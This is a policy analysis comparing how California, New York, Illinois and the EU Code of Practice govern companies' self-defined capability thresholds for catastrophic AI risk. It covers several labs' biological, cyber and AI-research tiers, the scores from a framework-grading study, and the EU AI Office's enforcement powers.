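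The statute's definition of catastrophic risk limits a company's choice of thresholds in two ways. It determines which dangers the thresholds must cover, so a framework with a biological threshold but nothing on cyberattacks or loss of control would have an obvious gap. It also gives a rough scale of harm. If a company's only biological threshold were the ability to help kill 10,000 people, that threshold would be too high, because a model that could help kill 200 people would fall below it but could still pose a catastrophic risk under the statute.

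Within those limits, the company still has a great deal of freedom, because it has to translate a definition based on harm into a threshold based on capability. That requires estimating how many people would try to misuse a model, how much the model would help them, and how often they would succeed. The statute gives no probability for any of this. If a company estimates that a release would raise the yearly chance of a large biological attack from 10 in 10,000 to 11 in 10,000, it has to decide for itself whether the extra 1 in 10,000 is "material", so two companies with the same estimates could set different thresholds.

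The wording also lets companies leave out some serious dangers. Because a cyberattack counts only if no human meaningfully supervises the model, a company could set its cyber threshold at full autonomy, as METR does in its template. An attack by a criminal gang that used a model to work faster, but directed it throughout, would fall outside the definition however much damage it did. A long series of small thefts totaling over $1 billion would also fall outside it, unless they formed a single incident. California's list also omits harmful manipulation of large populations, for which the Code requires tiers.

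The exclusion for public information arguably doesn't cover a model's guidance on making a weapon, even if every fact in it is published, because the guidance itself is not available elsewhere in "substantially similar form". In explaining why these models are dangerous, the committee contrasts a search engine, which might direct a person to information about deadly pathogens, with a model that can combine the information and guide the person through making one. That contrast counts against a company that might argue its model's advice only repeats published papers.

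### What the Legislature dropped between July and September 2025

An earlier version of SB 53 would have made companies disclose much more about their thresholds. When the bill reached the Assembly committee in July 2025, it required companies to describe their tests and mitigations but did not mention capability thresholds. The committee's first analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), for a hearing on 16 July, explains why this "may be insufficient". It quotes Google's statement that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Both companies told the public how close their models were to a defined danger level, which a list of testing procedures would not have revealed.

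The committee gave two reasons for requiring thresholds. Thresholds mark the point at which a model needs mitigations, and outside experts can test models against them to check what a developer has reported. The second reason holds only if the thresholds are specific enough for an outsider to apply. The July text partly ensured this by requiring companies to describe their thresholds "in specific detail" and to disclose how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments, but the enacted law contains neither requirement.

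Senator Wiener agreed to the committee's amendments, but the bill changed again before it passed.

| Subject | Committee amendments, July 2025 | Enacted text, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Describe them, and how the company tests for them, in specific detail | Describe how the company approaches defining and assessing them |
| Tiers | Optional | Optional |
| Response to a threshold | State what the company will do if a model reaches each one | Describe how mitigations follow from the assessments |
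| Report when a model is released | State whether the model reached a threshold and what the company did about it | Summarise the risk assessments and their results |
| First time a model reaches a threshold | Report it to the Attorney General within 15 days | No separate report |
| Decision to release | Publish the reasoning, the process and the limitations of the assessments | Describe the review process in the framework |
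| Independent audit | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Duty to follow the document | "Implement" it | "Implement" and "comply with" it |

The most important requirement lost from the July text was that a company tell the Attorney General within 15 days of discovering that a model had first reached the company's threshold, even if it never released the model. The July text classed this as a "critical safety incident", the same category as a dangerous loss of control. Under the enacted law, the summaries in a transparency report may reveal that a model reached a threshold, but only at release. For a model in internal use, the confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services may reveal this up to three months late, or later if the company has chosen a longer schedule.

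The dropped duty to report to the state attorney general when a threshold was reached would have given companies a reason to set thresholds high or define them loosely. The July text partly addressed this by requiring an independent auditor, from 2030, to identify any part of the company's document that was "not stated clearly enough to determine" whether the company had complied. The audit would have exposed vague thresholds without requiring the state to write better ones.

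According to the September analysis, legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless the Legislature amended it. The changes listed in the analysis include dropping the audit, simplifying the disclosure requirements and narrowing the set of reportable incidents. The analysis doesn't attribute the threshold changes to any particular opponent.

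Legislators also narrowed the harms that a threshold must address. The July bill covered models that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", which would have included a model that helps a criminal gang work faster. It also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", not just from a single incident. The committee's amendments broadened the harms in one respect, by lowering the number of victims from more than 100 to more than 50, and the final law kept that change.

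The enacted text strengthened the July version in a few places by adding an explicit duty to comply with the framework, a yearly review, and a requirement to describe how the company reviews its mitigations before extensive internal use. The Legislature kept company-defined thresholds and made companies' promises about them more clearly binding, but it removed most of the provisions that would have helped outsiders judge the thresholds.

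### New York requires more detail

New York's amended RAISE Act is modelled on California's SB 53 and uses the same compute and revenue tests. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025, she wrote that it lacked "adequate specificity" and that she had agreed changes with the legislature, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments, which replaced the original article, on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027.

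The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's item on thresholds word for word, including the phrase "which may include multiple-tiered thresholds", and defines catastrophic risk the same way. But the sentence introducing the ten subjects differs, since a California framework "describes how" the developer "approaches" each subject, while a New York framework "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" it.

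This difference could matter for thresholds. The company that relied on its safety team's view of what "substantially" helps a weapon-builder would have more difficulty in New York, where an official could reasonably ask what the team tests and what result would change its mind. "Handles" also refers more plainly than "approaches" to what the company does. But a company can describe a poor threshold in great detail, and New York's wording doesn't require a measurable threshold or a reason for choosing it. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, call the differences between the two states' laws "minor but meaningful" and think their convergence matters more.

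New York also gives companies slightly less control over when they report on internal use. A California company can replace the three-month schedule with another reasonable one by informing the state, but in New York a new office within the Department of Financial Services has to agree to the alternative. From 2028, that office must also publish a yearly report with any changes it recommends to the law. The office could use this report to propose rules for the thresholds, whereas California's yearly review concerns who the law covers.

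New York's legislature originally required an audit, but the requirement was dropped during months of negotiations marked by "heavy industry influence", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois followed California's wording even more closely than New York did. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same compute and revenue tests as California's law, the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same item on thresholds. It requires a framework that "describes how" the developer "approaches" each subject, and omits New York's phrase "in detail". The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to publish a framework begins a year later.

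The main addition is a yearly independent audit, which also begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. The auditor must have no financial interest in the company, and the audit fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must also be able to see the unredacted framework, so at least one outsider will read any thresholds redacted from the public version.

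The auditor reports on whether the company has "substantially complied" with the section, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. The auditor could check whether the framework describes a threshold, whether the company tested its models as described, and whether it applied the promised mitigations. The Act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the threshold marks a sensible level of danger. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says the audits confirm that companies comply "with their own standards".

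Even so, the audit may discourage vague definitions. Although Illinois did not copy the clause in California's July text that would have made auditors identify unclear passages, its auditors must certify a conclusion about compliance, which they can hardly do for a threshold that nobody can apply. If the framework refers only to "substantial" help with a weapon, the auditor must either accept the company's reading of that word or report that the evidence is inconclusive. A cautious auditor would probably press the company for a more precise definition. The company could also respond by promising less, since it is easier to show compliance with a modest commitment.

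Federal rules could displace more of the Illinois law than of the other two. All three laws let a company meet a designated federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's own. In California and New York, this replaces only the incident-reporting duty, so the company must still write its thresholds. The Illinois law treats a company that meets the federal standard as complying "with this Act" to that extent, which could arguably include the framework. The federal standard would first have to address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way and require audits at least as strict as those in Illinois.

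### One framework for several laws

Because the three state laws describe thresholds in the same words, a company can write one framework for all of them, though it would need enough detail for New York and would have to pass an audit in Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have created a de facto national standard, because developers of the most advanced models operate across the country. That standard covers what companies must describe, but it doesn't make their thresholds more alike.

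A company that has signed the Code and written its tiers properly should have little trouble with the thresholds item in any of the three states, because its tiers for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, cyber and loss-of-control risks cover the same dangers. A framework that barely satisfied California would fall well short of the Code. The state laws bind every company that meets their compute and revenue tests, even if it has refused to sign the Code.

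| Law or code | Are tiers required? | Who defines them? | Must the company justify them? | Must they be measurable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No. The company must describe its capability thresholds, which may have several tiers | The company | Only when it materially changes its framework | No |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | No. Same wording on thresholds, but the company must describe them "in detail" | The company | Only when it materially changes its framework | No |
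| Illinois, SB 315 | No. Same wording as California | The company | Only when it materially changes its framework | No, but an auditor must judge each year whether the company complied |
| EU Code, Safety and Security chapter | Yes, for each of the four specified risks, with at least one tier that the model has not reached | The company | Yes, from the start | Yes |

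## What tiers have companies written, and how much do they differ?

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a voluntary policy on severe risks that predates the laws and a newer document that explains how the company complies with them. Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025 and was the first major AI company to detail its plans for SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the framework would cover SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while its older Responsible Scaling Policy would stay voluntary and describe what the company thinks best practice should be. OpenAI followed on 28 May 2026 with a Frontier Governance Framework that covers SB 53 and the Code. OpenAI (2026) calls its older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and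 says it includes practices beyond what the law requires.

The two kinds of document don't cover the same risks. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, has no threshold for cyberattacks. The compliance framework covers them, along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. By July 2026, the framework also covered harmful manipulation (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic probably added this for the Code, since SB 53 doesn't cover manipulation.

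A company's voluntary policy may also use a different scale of harm from SB 53. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and a footnote says that separate documents cover SB 53's definition. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 53's definition starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A company that took its SB 53 tiers straight from such a policy could set them too high, which is one plausible reason for writing a separate document for the law.

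SB 53 binds a company only to the framework it publishes under that law, so a company can presumably drop a tier that appears only in a separate voluntary policy. It still can't make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April 2026, is the newest that the company lists. The company introduces it as a set of protocols for severe risks, not as a compliance document, but some of its wording is close to the Code's. For example, Google's assessors may consider whether a model could improve after testing and whether its safeguards could be "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". The Code requires a safety margin to cover these uncertainties, among others.

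Meta, Microsoft and xAI wrote their frameworks to fulfil the voluntary commitments from the Seoul summit. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists a Meta version from July 2025 and an xAI version from August 2025. Both predate SB 53, although a company can use an existing document to satisfy a new law. The descriptions of these three companies' tiers below come mainly from *Common Elements*, in which METR compiled excerpts from twelve policies. METR last updated it in December 2025, and companies revise their frameworks often, so the descriptions may be out of date.

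### Biological weapons

Biological weapons are the best risk to compare across companies, because all six address them and most describe the relevant capability in some detail. The table uses the companies' voluntary policies, including version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Some details for Meta, Microsoft and xAI come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which graded all twelve policies.

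| Company and date | Tiers, and the capability that defines them | What the tiers require | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | **Non-novel weapons:** significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage. **Novel weapons:** replaces the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to create a new weapon as harmful as COVID-19 or worse | Filters, access controls, adversarial testing and security measures. The higher tier extends protections at least as strong to more uses | The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks |
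| OpenAI, April 2025 | **High:** gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat. **Critical:** enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the full engineering or synthesis of a threat without people | High: safeguards before release and security controls during development. Critical: safeguards during development too | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
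| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | **Tracked level:** helps actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm. **Critical level 1:** the help adds expected harm on a severe scale | Both: safeguards and an assessment of the remaining risk. Critical: also a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) and stronger security for model weights | An internal governance body must find the remaining risk acceptable |
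| Meta, July 2025 | **Moderate, high and critical**, according to how far the model helps to bring about listed outcomes, such as small low-skilled groups acquiring known weapons | Critical: only a small number of experts have access | Mitigations must lower the risk to "moderate levels". Development stops if a critical risk can't be mitigated |
| Microsoft, as of December 2025 | **Low:** only public information. **Medium:** some help for an expert with a known threat. **High:** meaningful help for an expert with a novel threat, or for a medium-skilled person with a known one. **Critical:** meaningful help for an expert with a highly dangerous novel threat, or much lower barriers for a low-skilled person with a known one | Security measures linked to the level, and a second evaluation with safeguards in place | Deployment or development halts if mitigations are not ready |
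| xAI, August 2025 | No specific capability thresholds in the final version. The framework describes five steps in making a weapon | Refusals and monitoring, without a link to capability levels | xAI "may" temporarily shut a system down if the risks are "material and unjustifiable" |

Apart from xAI's, the companies' tiers are more alike than their labels. Each of these companies has a tier at or near the point where a model helps someone without specialist training produce a known weapon, and most have a higher tier for new weapons or for help to experts. This agreement gives some support to the argument that the industry has found a sensible starting point.

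Companies use the same tier names for different levels of capability, so a regulator who reads that two companies' models have both reached "High" can't tell whether the models have similar abilities. A model that gives novices meaningful help with a known biological weapon is High at OpenAI. At Microsoft, it could be High or Critical, depending on how much the novice knows and how much the model lowers the barriers. Help for an expert who is designing a new weapon can also be High at Microsoft, whereas OpenAI reserves Critical for a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new weapon.

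Companies also measure a model's help with an attack against different baselines. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. In its tier for novel weapons, Anthropic compares it with a world with only the best models of 2023. Meta considers how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. If anyone can already download a model that gives novices the same dangerous help as a new one, the new model could still reach the tiers at the first three companies, because their baselines are fixed. At Meta, it could fall short of the critical tier because its help would not be unique.

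All of these definitions depend on words of degree, such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "material". Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it can't yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. That may be an accurate account of the science, but the Code requires measurable tiers, so a signatory with definitions like these would need to supply the tests elsewhere, such as in a separate compliance document.

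Google's highest CBRN level is level 1. The tracked level it added in April 2026 is lower and serves as an earlier warning. If a model reached level 1, the Code would require Google to write another tier.

### Cyberattacks

For cyberattacks, Google has a single critical level. A model reaches it if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Google doesn't publish a test score for this level. Its evaluators set "alert thresholds", which may draw on test results and expert opinion, to warn them that a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google investigates how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response. If Google concludes the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, it may adjust the alert threshold instead of adding safeguards.

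Google recommends "Security Level 2+" at the critical level, which takes the second of RAND's five levels as a baseline and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. The company acknowledges that states might want to steal such a model, but argues that automated defences and social adaptation would limit the damage, so stronger security is probably not worthwhile. METR's template for an imaginary developer specifies SL3 at its own cyber tier. The two documents therefore set different security levels for the same danger, although their tiers may not mark the same capability.

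Meta is more concrete. It wants to prevent, among other outcomes, a fully automated attack on a company-sized network that follows best security practice. To count, the attack must cost much less than criminals would charge for the same service, take only a short time, or both. Meta's example of a capability that would enable such an attack is reliably solving complex hacking challenges at a professional level. This comes close to a measurable tier, although Meta would still have to choose the challenges and define "reliably". Meta also wants to prevent widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams, which goes beyond SB 53 because the law covers only single incidents.

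OpenAI applies its High and Critical levels to cybersecurity as well. High covers capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and Critical covers those that create a kind of threat with no ready precedent. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments.

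The announcement shows that a tier can affect what a company does. Under the Preparedness Framework, a Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if the company does not plan to release it. But "cannot rule out" is weaker than "has reached", and the Code would require OpenAI to write a tier above Critical, its highest, only if a model had reached Critical.

Microsoft places offensive cyber capabilities on the same four-level scale as weapons. xAI classes cyber weapons as malicious use and is concerned with attacks on critical infrastructure that cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to Stelling and colleagues, an earlier draft of xAI's framework had specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the cyber thresholds. The final version of August 2025 no longer contained them. xAI therefore never had to respond to them under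 a final framework, though the timing doesn't prove that it removed them because Grok 4 had exceeded them. METR still counts xAI among the companies with capability thresholds and notes that xAI's policy relies heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Both descriptions can be accurate if those benchmarks measure something other than dangerous capability, such as how a model behaves.

### Automated AI research

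Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have tiers for automated AI research, and Microsoft includes it under "advanced autonomy", though neither SB 53 nor the Code lists it as a separate risk. Companies worry about it because a model that speeds up AI development could make all the other dangers arrive sooner, and might leave people with less control over the result. In METR's summary of the risks each policy covers, neither Meta nor xAI has such a category, although xAI does address loss of control.

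The tiers for AI research contain more numbers than the others. Under Anthropic's policy, a model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also reached if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, and automation is plausibly the main cause. Progress must be double both the rate that Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI.

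Anthropic uses an example to explain what doubling the rate of progress means. If developers use three times as much computing power in a normal year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, the result is a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times. Anthropic (2026) clarified the definition in April because readers had pointed out that the earlier wording could also mean doubling researchers' productivity, a much lower bar.

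OpenAI has a threshold that is crossed when a generation of improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, takes one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. Anthropic and OpenAI use different baselines, but if the baselines were equal, a year's worth of normal progress would take six months at Anthropic's threshold and about ten weeks at OpenAI's. A threefold acceleration would then cross only Anthropic's threshold.

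Google has two critical levels. A model reaches the lower one when its use has made AI progress "substantially" faster than historical rates, a term Google doesn't quantify. It reaches the higher one when it can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. A system that did this at four times the cost of the staff would be within Anthropic's cost limit but probably not Google's.

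Companies can probably define tiers for AI research more precisely than tiers for biological risk, because they can measure how fast their own research is moving but can't run a real biological attack to see whether a model helps. Google says it can use its own progress as evidence because it doesn't expect outsiders to put more effort into AI research than it does. Measurement is still difficult. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the research threshold then in force, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it wanted.

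The safeguards at these tiers also differ. Google recommends SL3 for its lower level and SL4 for the higher one, but says SL4 will work only if the whole field adopts it. Anthropic also suggests security of about SL4, but only as a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security research projects, records of all critical development work, systematic tests of its models' tendencies, and a published risk report that at least one independent expert reviews.

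### How companies decide whether to proceed

Google has the most explicit rules for accepting risk. If a model is below all of the levels, Google treats the risk as acceptable. If a model has reached a misuse level, Google must find that safeguards have reduced the remaining risk "to an acceptable level" and that the model's weights are secure enough. Google sets out this procedure but does not specify how much risk is acceptable. It lists factors its reviewers may consider, including how well the safeguards work, how widely Google will release the model and how often people have tried similar misuse.

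Reviewers may also consider whether other public models are similarly capable and have weaker safeguards, in which case Google's release adds less risk. Such a model from a competitor can make a Google model easier to approve, but it can't lower the Google model's tier, because the baseline excludes generative AI. Google may also accept a lower level of security than it recommends if that level matches what other developers do for similar models.

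For misuse, Google requires a finding about deployment safeguards only before external release. A model can reach the biological level and stay in development or internal use without one, although it must still meet the security condition. For AI research, Google also requires the finding for internal uses it considers high-risk. Under the Code, a company must judge the risks acceptable during development and its own use too. Google deals with this by defining the risk at those stages as acceptable once the weights are secure enough.

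For each threshold, Anthropic sets out the measures it plans to take and, separately, a more ambitious standard that it thinks every leading developer should meet. It will not commit to that standard unilaterally, arguing that if careful companies paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. If a major part of its case for proceeding is that competitors are creating the same danger anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must both approve the risk report. It also promises to delay a highly capable model as needed if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained.

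OpenAI and Meta have shorter rules, which don't quantify "sufficiently minimize" or "moderate levels". METR found that nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Google are in both groups, while xAI has conditions only for halting deployment. METR also counts Anthropic in both groups, but based on a version of its policy that Anthropic has since replaced.

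### An invented example with one score and two tiers

In this invented example, companies A and B have both signed the Code, and SB 53 applies to both. Each has trained a model that solves 60 of 100 tasks on the same test of offensive cyber skills. Each company has a single cyber tier, which begins at 50 tasks solved for A and 75 for B. Both promise to check customers' identities and filter dangerous requests once a model reaches their tier.

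Chance alone doesn't explain the different outcomes. With 100 independent tasks, a score of 60 has a statistical uncertainty range of about 50 to 70, so the model is probably above A's line and below B's. If each company also adds a safety margin of a fifth, which the Code would allow where appropriate for the risk, the adjusted score is 72, still below B's line.

Under the Code, A's model has reached its only tier. A must define a higher one, perhaps at 85, and forecast when one of its models will exceed the current tier. A introduces the identity checks and filters, estimates the remaining risk and decides whether that risk is acceptable. If it is, A can release the model but must give its reasons in a report to the AI Office.

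B's model hasn't reached the first tier, so B doesn't need to add another tier or introduce the identity checks or filters. It must still estimate the probability and severity of harm, decide that the risk is acceptable, justify both its tier and its margin, and forecast when it will reach 75. It can then release the model with only its ordinary safeguards.

SB 53 requires less. A must introduce the identity checks and filters because it promised them in its framework, and it must summarise its assessment when it releases the model. B must publish a similar summary but does not have to add safeguards. Neither has to explain why it chose its number unless it later makes a material change to its framework.

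Both companies can therefore comply with both sets of rules, provided that B can defend 75 as an "appropriate" tier under the Code. Suppose that A also releases its model without the identity checks and filters. The two products are then equally capable and equally unprotected, but only A has violated SB 53, because it has broken its own framework. A therefore took on more legal risk by setting the more cautious tier.

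Outsiders usually can't compare scores across companies because the companies don't use a common test with published cut-offs. A score of 60 at one company may have no equivalent at another, and a score of 50 on a very difficult test could indicate more danger than 75 on an easy one.

### What the grading studies found

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The team included Papadatos, who argued for standard thresholds in the EU. They gave each company between 0% and 100% on each criterion, weighted the criteria by importance, and gave equal weight to each of four areas. Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

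| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing and evaluating risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

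The paper describes its standard as aspirational, and low scores are unsurprising in such a young field. A better comparison may be with what other AI companies already promise. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. It would score only 39% on analysing and evaluating risks, the area that includes tiers and acceptance criteria, so companies have less to copy from one another there.

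The scores are especially low for risk tolerance, defined as the most risk a company will accept. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others were below 10%. No company combined the severity of a harm with an acceptable probability. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm with numbers but gives no probability. The companies had published limits of some kind, and they were also scored on evidence of how they had set them, including whether they had sought outside guidance or public input and whether they had justified departures from industry norms. Almost every score was 0%. The exception was 10% for Google, which had mentioned relevant research and information from industry forums.

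Companies scored a little better on their tiers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each scored 50% for describing thresholds in words, but eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for quantifying them. None scored above 10% for measurable safeguards, such as a maximum rate at which attackers can get around a filter.

Two of the leading frameworks have changed since this assessment. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The current version has a clearer numerical threshold for AI research but weaker promises about what Anthropic will do alone, so its score could rise or fall. The paper's criticisms of Google also predate version 3.1 of Google's framework. They were that Google mostly used one level per risk and had no acceptance criteria for misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Google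 has since added a lower CBRN level and an acceptance rule for models that might evade oversight.

The study also has limits that a newer edition would share. It grades documents, so a company with good practices but a short framework would score badly, while one that broke detailed promises could score well. The study gives the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card despite having promised to share evaluation results. It also scored whether a company had a process, not how good the process was. In the invented example, A and B would get the same mark for having a numerical threshold, even if 75 were far too high. Some scoring was a matter of judgement, and SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third with 24%, as the study discloses.

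The Future of Life Institute's 2025 indicator sets Measure 4.1 of the Code beside the texts of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, so readers can check each company's wording for themselves. But the Institute paraphrases the measure as requiring thresholds for "acceptable systemic risk", which is stricter than the final Code. The Code requires capability tiers and an explanation of how the company uses them, so a company could fall short of the paraphrase and still comply. The comparison includes the same superseded version of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google's.

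Rankings also depend on what the graders include. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google because Meta described its threats and monitoring more explicitly. Google ranks ahead of Meta in the Institute's broader AI Safety Index, which has 33 indicators and also covers matters such as safety research.

Neither assessment covers the documents that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote for regulators. The Institute's comparison came out before both documents. Stelling and colleagues knew about Anthropic's compliance framework but graded its voluntary policy because that was more comprehensive. OpenAI's compliance framework did not appear until May 2026. The published grades for these two companies therefore apply to policies they can change more easily than the frameworks they wrote to satisfy the law.

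## Can a public authority reject a company's tiers?

Graders such as Stelling and colleagues can give a company's framework a low score, but the company doesn't have to change it. A public authority can do more, depending on what it accuses the company of.

An authority could accuse a company of breach, meaning that the company released a model without the safeguards it had promised for the tier the model had reached. It could also accuse the company of misdescription, for instance if the company told the public that a model was below a tier when its own tests suggested otherwise. Or it could accept that the company described its tiers accurately and followed them, but object that the tiers were inadequate because they allowed dangerous models to be released. Only this last objection rejects the company's definitions of its tiers, since the other two hold the company to them.

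### What the AI Office could object to

The AI Office would base its case on the duty in Article 55 to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office could find that a signatory had failed to assess a risk properly even if the signatory had defined its tiers, given reasons for them and followed them.

The Code's wording gives the Office several ways to make that case. Measure 4.1 requires "appropriate" tiers, so the Office can object to a tier that doesn't suit its purpose without proving bad faith. Because the company must also justify its method, the Office can reject that justification without first writing a better tier. Where the Code's standard is the state of the art, the Office can compare the company's work with the most advanced methods available, including those of researchers outside the industry.

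In the earlier invented example, company B's cyber tier begins at 75 tasks solved out of 100, and its model solves 60. The Office could ask why B chose 75. If B's best reason were that its model scored 60, the justification would fail. If B had evidence that models scoring below 75 cannot break into a well-defended network, the Office would need contrary evidence.

B would also have a reasonable defence, since the drafters deliberately removed the common scale that would have limited its choice. The Code defines best practice by what providers accept, so the AI Office could more easily reject one unusually lenient tier than tiers that are lenient across the whole industry. If the whole industry were lenient, the Office would have to rely on the state of the art or on its own tests.

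In the EU, a signatory that releases a model without the promised safeguards has broken a voluntary commitment, and the Commission would still have to show that the signatory also breached Article 55. That shouldn't be difficult, since the company's own framework would list the safeguards the company thought the risk required.

How the Office asks about a company's tiers matters if the company misdescribes them. The Commission can fine a company for a false, incomplete or misleading answer to a formal information request (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Office therefore has a reason to formally repeat a question that a company has already answered in informal talks.

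### The powers that came into force in August 2026

Companies can start using a tier without the AI Office's approval, so any rejection comes afterwards. Cornelißen summarises the four articles of the AI Act that give the Office its powers. The last column shows how each article applies to a disputed tier.

| Article | Power | How the Office could use it against a tier |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Ask for the tests and reasoning behind the chosen threshold |
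| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | Check whether a model below the tier can already do serious harm |
| 93 | Require compliance or risk mitigation, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Demand safeguards that the company's tier would not have triggered |
| 101 | Impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Punish a failure to assess or mitigate the risk, or a misleading answer |

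Evaluations matter most for an argument about inadequacy, because they let the Office test a model without relying on the company's scale. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the rules, and it entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, at any level that the company's employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging of what the evaluators do. This stops the company from learning which tests the Commission uses and preparing for them.

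The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with the company or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. The company may object to an expert but has no veto.

If these evaluators found that B's model could carry out damaging attacks even though it scored only 60, B would struggle to defend a tier that starts at 75. The Office could demand safeguards for the model without settling on a better number. B's definition of the tier would stay the same, but it would no longer determine how B had to treat that model.

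The Commission can also get a company to change the definition. According to Cornelißen, it normally holds a structured dialogue with the company before ordering measures under Article 93, and it can make binding any commitments the company offers there. B might offer to lower its tier to 50. B would still have written the number, but it could no longer raise it freely, because the implementing regulation lets the Commission reopen a closed case if a company breaks its binding commitments.

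A fine takes longer, because the Commission first opens proceedings, sends the company its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply in writing. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. These measures require only a prima facie finding of an infringement (one that looks sound on first examination) and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

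The AI Office's first choice for assessing compliance is "technical compliance dialogues", and it may use its enforcement powers where these talks are not sufficient, according to the European Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Office could therefore persuade a company to rewrite a tier without the public learning that it had objected.

### The first requests for information

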